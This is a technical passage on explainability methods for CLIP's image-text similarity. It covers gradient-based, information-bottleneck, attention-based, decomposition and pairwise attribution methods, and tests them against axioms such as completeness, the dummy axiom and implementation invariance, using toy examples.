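The cosine causes a further problem that the dot product doesn't have. The derivation that follows is original, although it turns out to be a special case of a published theorem. Let v be the image embedding before the division by its length, and u the caption's unit vector. The score is f(v) = u·v/‖v‖, and multiplying v by any positive number c leaves it unchanged, so f(cv) = f(v). Differentiating both sides with respect to c, at c = 1, gives

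$$\sum_k v_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_k}=0$$

The left side is the total attribution from *gradient times input*, a popular shortcut that multiplies each value by its gradient. At the final embedding, this total is zero for every image-caption pair, however well they match. In the toy model, the two coordinates' attributions are −0.23 and 0.23, which sum to zero, while the cosine is 0.87.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves the general version. It calls a function FullGrad-complete if gradient times input, summed over the inputs and the network's bias terms, equals the output. If two functions are FullGrad-complete, the same sum for their quotient is zero. The cosine is such a quotient, because u·v and ‖v‖ both double when v doubles.

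Integrated gradients fail at the same place if the path starts at the zero vector. All points αv on the path have the same cosine except the starting point, where it is 0/0. Code usually avoids this with a tiny constant in the denominator, which makes the cosine of the zero vector 0. Completeness then holds in theory, but the score rises from 0 to its full value very close to the start, so a sum over evenly spaced steps misses the rise.

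A nonzero baseline that points in another direction avoids this problem. The blank image's embedding, which is (1, 0) in the toy model, is a natural choice. The table gives the resulting attributions for the caption with both words.

| Target and method | Dog patch | Ball patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, either method | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Cosine, Shapley values | −0.066 | 0.487 | 0.421 |
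| Cosine, integrated gradients | −0.215 | 0.636 | 0.421 |

Both methods divide the same total differently. That total is 0.421, the full cosine of 0.868 minus the blank image's 0.447. Although the caption mentions a dog, both methods give the dog patch a negative number, because it turns the image vector away from the caption's direction once the ball is visible. The blank image's 0.447, more than half of the full cosine, appears in neither heatmap.

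Mehri and colleagues handle division differently, by treating the denominator as a constant when computing gradients. Applied to the cosine, this gives the dog patch 0.25, the ball patch 0.50 and the encoder's constant 0.12, which add up to 0.87 after rounding. But the method now explains a rescaled dot product rather than the cosine, and it gives the dog patch a positive number even though hiding that patch raises the cosine to 1. It also violates implementation invariance, because its results depend on where the network's code divides.

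### What layer normalisation does further back

Many methods attribute the score to a hidden layer instead of the final embedding. Transformers normalise at every layer. *Layer normalisation* subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, so it cancels any rescaling of the vector, much as the cosine does. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much of the gradient-times-input total remains after a step back through this operation:

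$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\;\sum_i R(y_i)$$

R(xᵢ) and R(yᵢ) are the attributions before and after the normalisation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 of the total attribution remains.

Skip connections make the cancellation inexact one step further back. A block in CLIP's encoders takes the hidden states z and returns z + B(N(z)), where N is the normalisation and B is an attention or feed-forward layer. If we multiply z by c, the block returns cz + B(N(z)). Only the first term scales with c, so the score can change. Gradient times input then sums to the rate at which the score changes with c, which is neither the score nor its difference from any baseline. This rate reflects the balance between what the skip connection carries and what the later layers add.

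A path from zero still has a jump near its start. For a hidden state with variance 1, shrinking z to a tenth of its size leaves N(z) at 99.95% of its full size. The next layer B therefore receives almost the same input everywhere on the path except very close to zero. Mehri and colleagues prove that integrated gradients with a fixed number of steps can't avoid this numerical error. In their tests with 50 steps and a zero baseline, the attributions missed the required total by 8.2 on average for a large CLIP image encoder and by 5.1 for a SigLIP one. These networks had been retrained to output ImageNet class scores, so the errors are not in units of cosine. The 2017 rule of thumb that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% is therefore unsafe for these encoders.

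### The information bottleneck

A different family of methods measures how much of the image's hidden representation can be replaced with noise before the match with the text gets worse. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach for image classifiers. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) adapted it to CLIP under the name M2IB.

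M2IB inserts a noise layer into one encoder, usually after layer 9 of 12. Each hidden value r gets its own dial λ between 0 and 1, and the next layer receives

$$z=\lambda r+\sigma(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. At λ = 1 the value passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes. The method then adjusts all the dials to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(e_T,\,g(z))\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

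The first term is the average cosine between the caption's embedding e_T and the embedding that the remaining layers, g, compute from the noisy states. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by β, which measures how far the noisy states are from pure noise. Wang and colleagues copy one image-caption pair ten times with different noise and run ten optimisation steps. In Schulz and colleagues' original method, the heatmap shows the divergence at each position, summed over the values there. A position is bright if the optimisation preserved its information despite the penalty. For the text heatmap, M2IB repeats the procedure in the text encoder with the image embedding fixed, so the two heatmaps still don't show which patch matched which word.

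Both terms come from *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Ideally, the noisy states would share as much information as possible with the caption's embedding and as little as possible with the image. Neither amount is computable, so Wang and colleagues replace each with a bound. The divergence is an upper bound on the information shared with the image. For the caption, they assume that its embedding follows a normal distribution with variance 1 around g(z). Both vectors have length 1, so the log of the density is

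$$-\tfrac12\lVert e_T-g(z)\rVert^2+\text{const}=\cos(e_T,g(z))-1+\text{const}$$

The cosine enters the method as a stand-in for a lower bound on the information, up to a constant that doesn't affect which dials are best. A different assumed variance would multiply the cosine by a different factor, so this factor is a modelling choice, which β absorbs.

The method has a different guarantee from completeness. Schulz and colleagues show that if the divergence is zero in a region, the network doesn't need information from that region for its prediction, because the divergence overestimates the information that passes. They add that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. Suppose a photograph shows two identical dogs and either is enough for the match. The optimiser can reduce the information that passes by replacing one dog's features with noise, and that dog's region then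 gets zero attribution even though the model normally responds to both.

This may explain a weakness that Wang and colleagues report. For captions about a sea and a bridge, M2IB highlighted only part of the object. They suggest that CLIP relies on only a few patterns in the image. But the objective penalizes every bit of information kept, so it would drop the redundant parts of a sea even if CLIP used all of them. They also found that a smaller β enlarges the highlighted area, which fits this explanation.

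M2IB satisfies no version of completeness for the similarity score. Its attributions are non-negative amounts of information, and their sum is not a difference between two cosines. *Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution with Cross-Attention Guidance*, by Bourigault, Bourigault and Mandic, presents a variant that keeps the cosine objective but adds an attention network, trained together with the bottleneck parameters, that modifies the caption's embedding according to the image. CLIP has no such connection between its encoders, so the cosine that the variant maximises is no longer the one CLIP computes.

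### The Narrowing Information Bottleneck and its three theorems

In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) aim to fix M2IB. They object that its heatmaps vary with the random noise and β, and that a divergence can't show that a region counts against the match. In their example, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the caption is about a dog. They present their method as satisfying the attribution axioms, a claim made for few other CLIP methods.

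The method replaces the many dials with a single number λ that scales all hidden values at layer 9 together:

$$\tilde z(\lambda)=\lambda z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Theorem 1 is about the information that the noisy states share with the image x. It states that a smaller λ gives a smaller upper bound on this information, and that the information is zero at λ = 0. The proof compares the noisy states with pure noise, as M2IB does, and gets the bound

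$$I(\tilde z(\lambda),x)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The upper bound increases with λ, but the proof doesn't show that the information itself shrinks as λ decreases, because quantities need not have the same order as their upper bounds. A different argument shows that it does. Dividing the noisy states by λ loses no information and gives z plus noise of size σ/λ, so a smaller λ means more noise on the same signal, which can't add information.

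Theorem 2 states that the strict ordering of the bounds holds as σ goes to zero. Zhu and colleagues need this limit to remove the randomness from the method. But for every λ above zero, the bound goes to infinity as σ goes to zero, so both sides of the inequality are infinite in the limit. The proof in the appendix doesn't address this. It lets λ₁² − λ₂² go to zero, which makes the two settings converge, and concludes that the difference between the bounds goes to zero. But the theorem is about two fixed, different settings, and a difference of zero would contradict the strict inequality anyway.

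The bounds can be far above the actual information. Suppose one hidden value is 1 for half of all images and −1 for the other half. It can carry at most one bit, or 0.69 nats. With σ = 0.01, the bound is 5,000 nats at λ = 1 and 1,250 nats at λ = 0.5. The actual information is 0.69 nats in both cases, because noise this small never hides the sign.

Without noise, narrowing the bottleneck removes no information until λ reaches zero, because anyone who knows λ can recover z by dividing λz by λ. Layer normalisation does nearly the same division inside the network. The bottleneck would close gradually if a fixed amount of noise were added, but the final method adds none.

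Theorem 3 is correct and does not depend on the other two. Let F be the information that the hidden states share with Y, the other input. F changes as λ rises from 0 to 1, and the method credits each position with its part of that change. The theorem states that these credits add up to F at λ = 1 minus F at λ = 0. This follows in the same way as the completeness of integrated gradients, and it holds for any sufficiently smooth F. Without noise, the hidden states are simply λz, and position i gets

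$$A_i=\sum_c z_{ic}\int_0^1 F_{ic}(\lambda z)\,d\lambda$$

Here c indexes the values at the position, and F_ic is the derivative of F with respect to one of those values. These credits are integrated gradients at layer 9, with a baseline of zeros. The method is complete, deterministic and able to produce negative values because it uses integrated gradients, not because of the information theory.

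### Cosine in place of information

Zhu and colleagues then replace the mutual information with the cosine between the two embeddings, citing Wang and colleagues and calling it "an equivalent replacement", but the two are not equivalent. Mutual information is defined over a whole distribution of images and captions and can't be negative, whereas a cosine is computed for one pair and can be negative. If an encoder always pointed the image embedding directly away from the caption's embedding, the cosine would be −1, its lowest possible value, but the mutual information would be as high as it could be, because each embedding would determine the other.

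M2IB has a better case for using the cosine than Zhu and colleagues do. It needs only an objective that rises when the states predict the caption better, and the cosine comes from an explicit approximation to that objective. Zhu and colleagues attribute the value itself, and the gap between the bound and the information can change with λ. Their first two theorems also concern information shared with the image, while the third concerns information shared with Y, and the text then substitutes the cosine for the information shared with the image.

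The replacement preserves completeness because Theorem 3 also holds for the cosine. Even without the information theory, the attributions at layer 9 sum to the cosine of the pair minus the cosine that the network produces when every hidden value at layer 9 is zero. This is arguably more useful than a sum of bits for explaining a similarity score.

### What completeness at layer 9 says about pixels and words

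The zero state at layer 9 differs from the hidden states of a blank image, which are not zero because a blank image still has position vectors and a class token. There may be no image that produces zeros everywhere. The total that the method divides therefore differs from the photograph's score minus a blank image's score.

The numerical sum may also miss this total. Zhu and colleagues use ten steps, and the first block after the bottleneck normalises its input, so most of the jump near λ = 0 can fall between the baseline and the first step. Their results suggest that the text attributions have not converged. On the Flickr8k dataset, they measured how much score the pair loses when only the highest-ranked words remain. This loss rose from 0.38 with five steps to 0.83 with twenty, while the matching measure for images stayed at about 1.45. If the text attributions had converged, more steps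 would give about the same result, though the change doesn't identify the cause.

Even an exact sum would divide the score among positions at layer 9, not among image patches. Schulz and colleagues resize their hidden-layer heatmap to the size of the image, reasoning that convolutional networks keep information in place, and they choose a layer that still contains local information. Attention layers don't guarantee this, because by layer 9 each position can contain content from every patch. The problem is most extreme after the final attention layer, where the image embedding depends only on the class token. A complete method applied there gives the class token all the credit and each patch position exactly zero, whatever the image shows. At layer 9, some credit can already go to the class token, which has no location in the image.

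Tokens in the text encoder cannot attend to later tokens, so credit for a word can move to later positions but not to earlier ones. By the last layer, all of the credit is on the end marker.

The appendix proofs of the other axioms have the same limitation. For sensitivity, Zhu and colleagues cite the sum in Theorem 3. This argument is sound for hidden values, because a hidden value of zero gets zero credit. It doesn't cover a change to one patch, which can alter the hidden states at many positions and leave the patch's own position with no credit.

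The proof of implementation invariance is a single sentence that cites the chain rule, and the claim is false when the input is the image. Two networks can compute the same function of the image, such as 1 + 2x₁ + 4x₂, and still receive different attributions. Suppose the first network keeps each patch at its own position, while the second swaps the two patches in its early layers and has the weights in its later layers swapped to match. The method then gives the dog's position 2 in the first network and 4 in the second. Completeness holds in both, with a total of 6.

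Real encoders are less extreme, since skip connections carry each patch's own content forward at its position. This makes a resized heatmap plausible, but it doesn't bound how much content has moved elsewhere. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, 2025) addresses the choice of layer by sharing one bottleneck across several layers. It guarantees that the discarded activations are unnecessary in each of those layers, but this guarantee also covers only activations, not the pixels they came from.

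The classical theorems apply to pixel attributions only if the path starts at the pixels. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance for the image when they are computed through the whole image encoder, from a blank image to the photograph, with the caption fixed. Ten steps along this path would take about as many gradient evaluations as ten steps at layer 9. The position vectors also keep the path away from the zero state, but the number of steps needed for an accurate sum would still have to be checked for each encoder.

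## Explanations read from attention, gradients and internal components

Integrating gradients through a whole encoder takes many passes, and estimating Shapley values takes thousands. Many CLIP heatmaps therefore come from faster rules, which use quantities the network computes anyway and need one forward pass and at most a few backward passes.

Most of those quantities come from attention. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. A token's attention weights are the softmax of the dot products between its query and all the keys, and the token receives the sum of the values weighted by them. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own attention weights.

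### Four rules and the reasons given for them

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, track how attention mixes the tokens. Their relevance matrix R starts as the identity, because each token contains only itself before the first attention layer. Every layer then updates it:

$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A\,R$$

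A holds one head's attention weights, and ∇A holds the derivatives of the score with respect to them. The rule multiplies the two entry by entry, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads to get Ā. In the update R + ĀR, the first term represents the skip connection, and the second carries forward what each token took in at earlier layers. The class token's row of the final R gives the image heatmap, and the end marker's row gives the caption heatmap.

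The method uses gradients because heads differ in importance, so a plain average over heads would distort the map. The paper has further rules for models in which image and text attend to each other, but CLIP's encoders need only this one. Chefer and colleagues tested their method on two question-answering models, an object detector and an image classifier, but not on CLIP. In those tests, it mostly matched or beat earlier methods.

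Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is older and was designed for convolutional networks. It takes the hidden values x at some layer, where x_ci is the value in channel c at location i, and weights each channel by its average gradient over the n locations. In the notation used here, the formula that *IS-CAM* (2020) gives is

$$L_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \bar g_c\,x_{ci}\Big),\qquad \bar g_c=\frac1n\sum_j\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{cj}}$$

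In Grad-CAM, a channel matters if the score responds to it, and a location matters if such channels are active there. On CLIP's Vision Transformers, people apply it one layer before the end. The final patch vectors have no gradient, because only the class token enters the score.

CLIP Surgery starts from those final patch vectors anyway. The most direct heatmap projects each of them into the shared space and takes its cosine with the caption. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, found that this map gave the background higher values than the object, for five CLIP models on four datasets. They blame attention that links unrelated regions, since queries and keys come from different learned matrices and nothing in training ties a patch to a word. Their repair compares values with values instead:

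$$\mathrm{softmax}(\kappa\,QK^\top)\,V\;\;\longrightarrow\;\;\mathrm{softmax}(\kappa\,VV^\top)\,V$$

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and κ is a scale. The altered attention runs in a second path beside the original network, starting around the seventh block and skipping the feed-forward layers. Li and colleagues skip these layers because their outputs are poorly aligned with the correct captions. The last feed-forward layer's output had an average cosine of only 0.12 with the correct captions, lower than the final embedding's cosine with wrong captions.

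A second repair removes spots that light up for any caption, even an empty one. In the paper this is an operation on feature vectors, but summing over the channels reduces it to

$$S_{iT}=\cos(f_i,e_T)-\frac1M\sum_{U}w_U\cos(f_i,e_U)$$

where f_i is the vector of patch i, e_T is the caption's embedding, and U runs over all M captions in the list. The weights w average 1 and are larger for captions that match the whole image. This is a contrast with a foil, like the one Lin and colleagues use, so a patch's value depends on which other captions are in the list. With only one caption, Li and colleagues subtract the response to an empty string. Finally, they rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.

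Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, object that a similarity map only follows the forward pass, so it can highlight features that the score never uses. They derive their own rule from the score through a series of approximations. First, they treat everything after an attention layer as linear, which turns the image embedding into a sum with one term per layer. For one layer, let o be what the class token receives from attention. They replace the score with a linear function of o that has the same gradient, w = ∂s/∂o. Because o is the sum of the values v_i weighted by attention a_i, this function splits by position:

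$$s\approx\sum_c w_c\,o_c=\sum_i\sum_c w_c\,a_i\,v_{ic}$$

Two more changes produce the heatmap. Zhao and colleagues found the softmax weights in CLIP extremely sparse, so they replace a_i with λ_i, the query–key product rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the patches. They also drop negative values:

$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Grad-ECLIP uses the last layer for images and adds up the last eight layers for captions. In the paper's examples, the explanation for the word "holding" highlights a person's hands, and the one for "standing" highlights the legs. Deleting the pixels that Grad-ECLIP ranks highest lowered CLIP's classification accuracy faster than deleting those ranked highest by most rival methods.

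Replacing a_i with λ changes the weights substantially. Suppose the scaled query–key products for three patches are 10, 5 and 0. Softmax gives the patches 99.3%, 0.7% and almost none of the attention, while λ gives them weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The second patch therefore gets half the first patch's weight under λ, even though it supplies less than 1% of what the class token receives.

### When Grad-CAM is a one-step integrated gradient

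Hamilton and colleagues related Grad-CAM to integrated gradients, a method with known axioms. Their features are the locations in a chosen layer, which a soft mask fades in from zero, so integrated gradients take the same form as in Zhu and colleagues' method at layer 9. If a single sample at the end of the path, the actual input, replaces the integral, the result for location i is the sum over channels c of the activation x_ci times the derivative of the network's output with respect to x_ci. If the derivative for each channel is the same at every location, it equals its average over locations, ḡ_c, and the sum becomes Grad-CAM without the ReLU. Their proposition states that the two methods agree only under this condition, and that when derivatives vary by location, as they typically do, Grad-CAM violates the dummy axiom.

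The violation comes from averaging gradients across locations. Hamilton and colleagues construct a search engine that multiplies the left half of the feature map by zero before comparing two images, so nothing on the left can affect the score and the gradients there are zero. Grad-CAM averages these zeros with the gradients from the right and applies the average everywhere, so it also highlights features on the left. For an example with two locations and one channel, suppose f = 2x₂, which ignores x₁, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The gradients are 0 and 2, with average 1, so Grad-CAM assigns 3 to the first location and 1 to the second, while the correct values are 0 and 2.

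The proof covers the "if" direction. The "only if" direction is slightly too strong for a single image, because differences between derivatives can cancel across channels or occur where the features are zero. Likewise, a function with varying derivatives can't violate the dummy axiom if it has no dummy features. But an axiom has to hold for every model, so one counterexample is enough to show that it fails.

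CLIP is very unlikely to meet the condition. The class token gives each location a different attention weight, so the derivatives differ by location even if everything else is linear. Meeting the condition would not ensure completeness. A model that averages its features and computes a cosine similarity has equal derivatives everywhere, but its one-sample attributions sum to zero, as gradient times input does at CLIP's final embedding.

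Hamilton and colleagues also measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and the total that completeness requires. For four image-search networks, Grad-CAM's average gap ranged from 0.46 to 14.9, although a cosine can't change by more than 2. They reduced the gap to between 0.02 and 0.05 by computing the integral instead of taking one sample. With this change, the guarantees of integrated gradients hold for locations in the chosen layer, but not for pixels.

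### Testing the rules against the axioms

All four rules violate completeness because their maps contain no negative numbers. A photograph can score lower than the blank image, and completeness would then require its attributions to sum to a negative number.

Even if Grad-ECLIP kept negative values, its patch scores would not always sum to the cosine or to its increase over a blank image. In the toy model with both caption words, if the skip connection contributes the constant (1, 0) and attention adds (2, 0) from the dog patch and (0, 2) from the ball patch, everything up to the cosine is linear, as the derivation assumes. The gradient of the cosine at (3, 2) is (−0.076, 0.114), so the dog patch gets −0.15 and the ball patch 0.23, which sum to 0.08. The cosine is 0.87, which is 0.42 higher than for the blank image. The sums differ because the gradient gives the cosine's slope at that point,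 and a linear function with the same slope can have a different value. The ReLU then sets the dog patch's negative score to zero, which hides its negative effect.

The other two axioms fail as well. The table names a counterexample for each case; all are original except the half-masked image.

| Rule | Dummy axiom | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Attention relevance | two heads that cancel | two heads that cancel |
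| Grad-CAM | half-masked image | patches that swap positions |
| CLIP Surgery | encoder blind to pixels | doubled values |
| Grad-ECLIP | encoder blind to pixels | idle head |

Suppose an encoder's only two heads have identical attention weights and opposite outputs. Whatever the image shows, one head adds 2 to the score through a particular patch and the other subtracts 2, so the patch has no effect. Chefer and colleagues' rule discards the −2 before averaging over the heads, which gives the patch a relevance of 1. Deleting both heads leaves the encoder's function unchanged but reduces the patch's relevance to 0.

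Grad-CAM also explains the earlier pair of networks differently, even though both compute 1 + 2x₁ + 4x₂, because one of them swaps the two patches in its early layers. For a picture of the dog alone, Grad-CAM gives the dog's position 3 in one network and 0 in the other.

If the encoder weights that read the patches' colours are set to zero, every image produces the same embedding, so every patch is a dummy. But the position vectors still make the tokens differ. CLIP Surgery rescales any differences so that one patch has the value 1, and Grad-ECLIP can give credit to values that contain only a position. One could defend these attributions by treating the position vector as part of the patch, so that hiding a patch removes its whole token. Under that different definition of absence, the attributions describe tokens rather than what the picture shows.

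Doubling all the value vectors in an attention layer and halving the output projection matrix leaves CLIP's architecture and the function it computes exactly the same. But VVᵀ becomes four times as large, so CLIP Surgery's attention becomes sharper and its map can change.

If the network multiplies a head's output by zero, the head's queries and keys have no effect on the score. They still affect Grad-ECLIP's heatmap, because Grad-ECLIP computes λ from the query–key products over all channels.

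Chefer and colleagues' rule also violates linearity. This matters for CLIP because some users explain the cosine and others explain the cosine times the learned scale of about 100. After two layers, R contains the terms Ā₁, Ā₂ and Ā₂Ā₁. Multiplying the score by 100 multiplies the first two terms by 100 and the third by 10,000, so the two groups get maps with different relative weights for the same preference.

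These counterexamples rule out guarantees that hold for every model, but they don't show how large the errors are on a trained CLIP, which remains unsettled. Zhao and colleagues give no bound on the error of their approximations, and the gaps that Hamilton and colleagues measured for Grad-CAM are from image-to-image search.

### An exact sum over layers, heads and positions

Some of Grad-ECLIP's approximations are avoidable. If one keeps the softmax weights and includes every layer, the split by position becomes part of an exact identity. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the fact that each block of a Vision Transformer adds its output to a running total. Before the division by length, the image embedding is therefore

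$$g(I)=P z^0_{\mathrm{cls}}+\sum_{l,h,i}c_{i,l,h}+\sum_l P m^l,\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,a_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

P is the final projection, z⁰_cls is the class token's starting vector, and mˡ is what the feed-forward part of layer l adds to the class token. Each c is what head h in layer l copies from position i, which is the hidden vector there multiplied by the head's matrix W and the class token's attention weight a. A large CLIP model with 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 positions has almost 99,000 c terms.

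Every term is a vector in the shared space, so its contribution to the score is its dot product with the caption's embedding. Dividing each contribution by the product of the two embeddings' lengths gives values that sum exactly to the cosine. As in Mehri and colleagues' approach, this treats the length of the image embedding as a fixed number.

Layer normalisation before the projection seems to break the sum, because it isn't linear. Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the network once, record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the class token's final vector x, and rewrite the operation as

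$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,x-\Big(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}-\beta\Big)$$

where γ and β are learned. With μ and σ fixed, the first factor is a constant that they merge into P. They divide the bracket equally among all the attention terms. The normalisations at the start of each block need no such treatment, because the sum contains only the blocks' outputs.

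The equal division is a convention. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one could instead subtract from each term its own mean and divide only β. The terms add up to the same embedding either way, but the heatmaps can differ.

The heatmaps are not quite exact. To make them, Gandelsman and colleagues add up the terms at each position and write the embedding as the sum over positions, which leaves out the feed-forward terms and the class token's starting vector. They justify this by replacing the feed-forward terms with their averages over ImageNet, which lowered classification accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Replacing all attention terms except those of the last four layers with their averages also had little effect. These tests show that the replaced terms vary little in ways that affect classification, but their averages could still be a large part of any one score.

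The decomposition into components supports predictions about interventions, because replacing one head's direct term changes the sum by a known amount, apart from the final rescaling. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled heads by the descriptions that best fit their outputs, and found some that specialise in colours, shapes or places. On photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, they replaced the location heads' terms with averages, which raised one model's accuracy on the worst-affected group from 48% to 73%.

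### Why positions are not regions

An exact sum over positions need not tell us what happens when part of the picture changes. One reason is that content moves between positions, as it can before layer 9 in Zhu and colleagues' method. Suppose the photograph also shows a patch of lawn that the network ignores, and an early layer stores the dog's content at the lawn's position. For the caption with both words, the exact sum for the dot product is then

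- constant: 1
- dog position: 0
- ball position: 4
- lawn position: 2

These numbers add up to 7, as they should. But covering the dog lowers the score by 2, and covering the lawn changes nothing. The dummy axiom therefore fails for the picture even though the sum is exact, and subtracting a blank image's terms would not fix this. This is a concern for CLIP because most of the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers. In a 24-layer model, their input vectors have already been through at least 20 rounds of mixing.

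Content that stays at its own position can also change what other positions contribute, through the attention weights. Suppose the class token attends equally to two patches. The first has a value of zero, and the second would contribute 8 if it had all the attention. The score is 4, and the exact sum gives 0 to the first patch and 4 to the second. If hiding the first patch shifts its share of attention to the second, the score rises to 8. The first patch therefore lowered the score by 4, but the sum misses this effect because it counts only what each position contributes under the attention weights computed from the whole image. The standard deviation in the final normalisation depends on the whole image in the same way.

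Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they study only direct effects, not how early layers influence later ones. Their heatmaps still outline objects well, which suggests that positions keep much of their own content in typical photographs.

### Rebuilding CLIP so that the sum reaches the pixels

*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) avoids internal positions by changing the network. A network of linear layers and ReLUs computes y = W(x)x + b(x), where the matrix W(x) and the vector b(x) depend on which ReLUs are active. W(x) is the gradient, and it would summarise the computation exactly if the bias term b(x) were zero. When b(x) is nonzero, W(x)x doesn't add up to the output, so completeness fails.

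Removing the biases makes the sum exact but leaves W(x) hard to interpret. Arya and colleagues therefore also replace each linear unit, which computes the product of its weights w and its input, with a B-cos unit:

$$f(x)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w^\top x$$

Here ŵ is w divided by its length. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit with normalised weights. With B = 2, the value Arya and colleagues use, the output shrinks when the input points in a different direction from the weights, so training favours weights that resemble the patterns they detect. Each unit still computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but the weights depend on the input. Multiplying the layers' matrices gives a single matrix W(x) for the whole network, so y = W(x)x exactly.

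Training such a network from scratch would take a lot of compute, so Arya and colleagues convert an existing one. They keep its ReLUs and its unnormalised weights, encode each colour s as the pair s and 1 − s so that they can draw W(x) in colour, set all biases to zero and B to 2, and then fine-tune. For CLIP, they converted a ResNet-50 image encoder and trained it to reproduce the original's embeddings, leaving the text encoder unchanged. The version trained on ImageNet pictures nearly matched the original's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (59% against 60%), but was much less accurate on car models (37% against 54%) and photographed house numbers (11% against 30%). The converted encoder is therefore a different model, and its explanations do not explain the original CLIP.

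The converted model satisfies completeness at the pixels by construction. It has no biases, so an input of zeros gives an output of zero, and the pixel contributions sum to the dot product of the image and caption embeddings. For cosine similarity, this again requires holding the image embedding's length fixed. Zero again represents the average colour, so a pixel of exactly that colour gets no credit.

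Arya and colleagues found that explaining the model's own similarity gave diffuse maps, which they traced to the last layer's averaging over locations. They got much more focused maps by weighting each location's vector by a power of its cosine with the caption. However, the contributions in these maps sum exactly to the reweighted similarity, not to the score that the model uses for classification.

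Even at the pixel level, an exact linear map doesn't predict what happens when a pixel is hidden, because the map changes with the input. For example, a B-cos unit with weights (1, 0), B = 2 and input (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, all of it credited to the first input. Setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, an increase of two thirds, even though the second input's contribution was zero.

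Input-dependent linear maps in general also violate implementation invariance. The function x₁x₂ can be written as a weight of x₁ applied to x₂, which gives the credit to x₂, or as a weight of x₂ applied to x₁, which gives it to x₁. A network that computes the first version and subtracts the second always outputs zero but gives both variables nonzero credit, which violates the dummy axiom. It is less clear whether B-cos networks can contain such pairs, because their weights depend on the input only in particular ways. Arya and colleagues' theoretical arguments concern the conversion and do not settle this question.

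## Completeness for pairs of patches and words

The case for attributing a similarity score to pairs comes from multiplying out a dot product. Suppose the image embedding were a plain sum with one vector **u** per patch, and the text embedding a plain sum with one vector **w** per word. The score would then be a sum of small dot products, one for each combination of a patch and a word:

$$\Big(\sum_i \mathbf u_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j \mathbf w_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}\mathbf u_i\cdot\mathbf w_j$$

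*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) starts from a case like this, where the same linear map processes both inputs. Each part of such a score depends on both a patch and a word. A heatmap with one number per patch has to add up each patch's pairs, which is why the two toy models with different pairings had identical heatmaps.

Unlike the encoders in this case, real encoders are nonlinear and output a nonzero vector even for a blank input. Integrated Jacobians, a pairwise method, handles the nonlinearity exactly, but it leaves out part of the score because the output for a blank input is not zero.

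### From four scores to a matrix

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) introduced integrated Jacobians for models that compare two sentences using one shared encoder. *Explaining Vision-Language Similarities in Dual Encoders with Feature-Pair Attributions* (Möller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to CLIP. Its 2025 revision has the title already cited here for Moeller and colleagues (Möller and Moeller are the same person).

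Let x be the image and x′ its baseline, a black image. Let y be the caption and y′ its baseline, a sequence of padding tokens. The derivation starts from four scores:

$$\Delta=s(x,y)-s(x',y)-s(x,y')+s(x',y')$$

The first term is the score to be explained. The second subtracts the score for the caption paired with a black image, and the third subtracts the score for the photograph paired with padding. Both subtracted scores include the score for the black image paired with padding, so the fourth term adds it back once.

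Now group the terms as [s(x, y) − s(x′, y)] − [s(x, y′) − s(x′, y′)]. Each bracket is the effect of the image on the score, first with the real caption and then with padding. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the difference between the brackets is an integral over the text, from y′ to y. The effect of the image is itself a difference, between x and x′, so the same theorem turns it into an integral over the image:

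$$\Delta=\sum_{i,j}\int_{y'}^{y}\!\int_{x'}^{x}\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j$$

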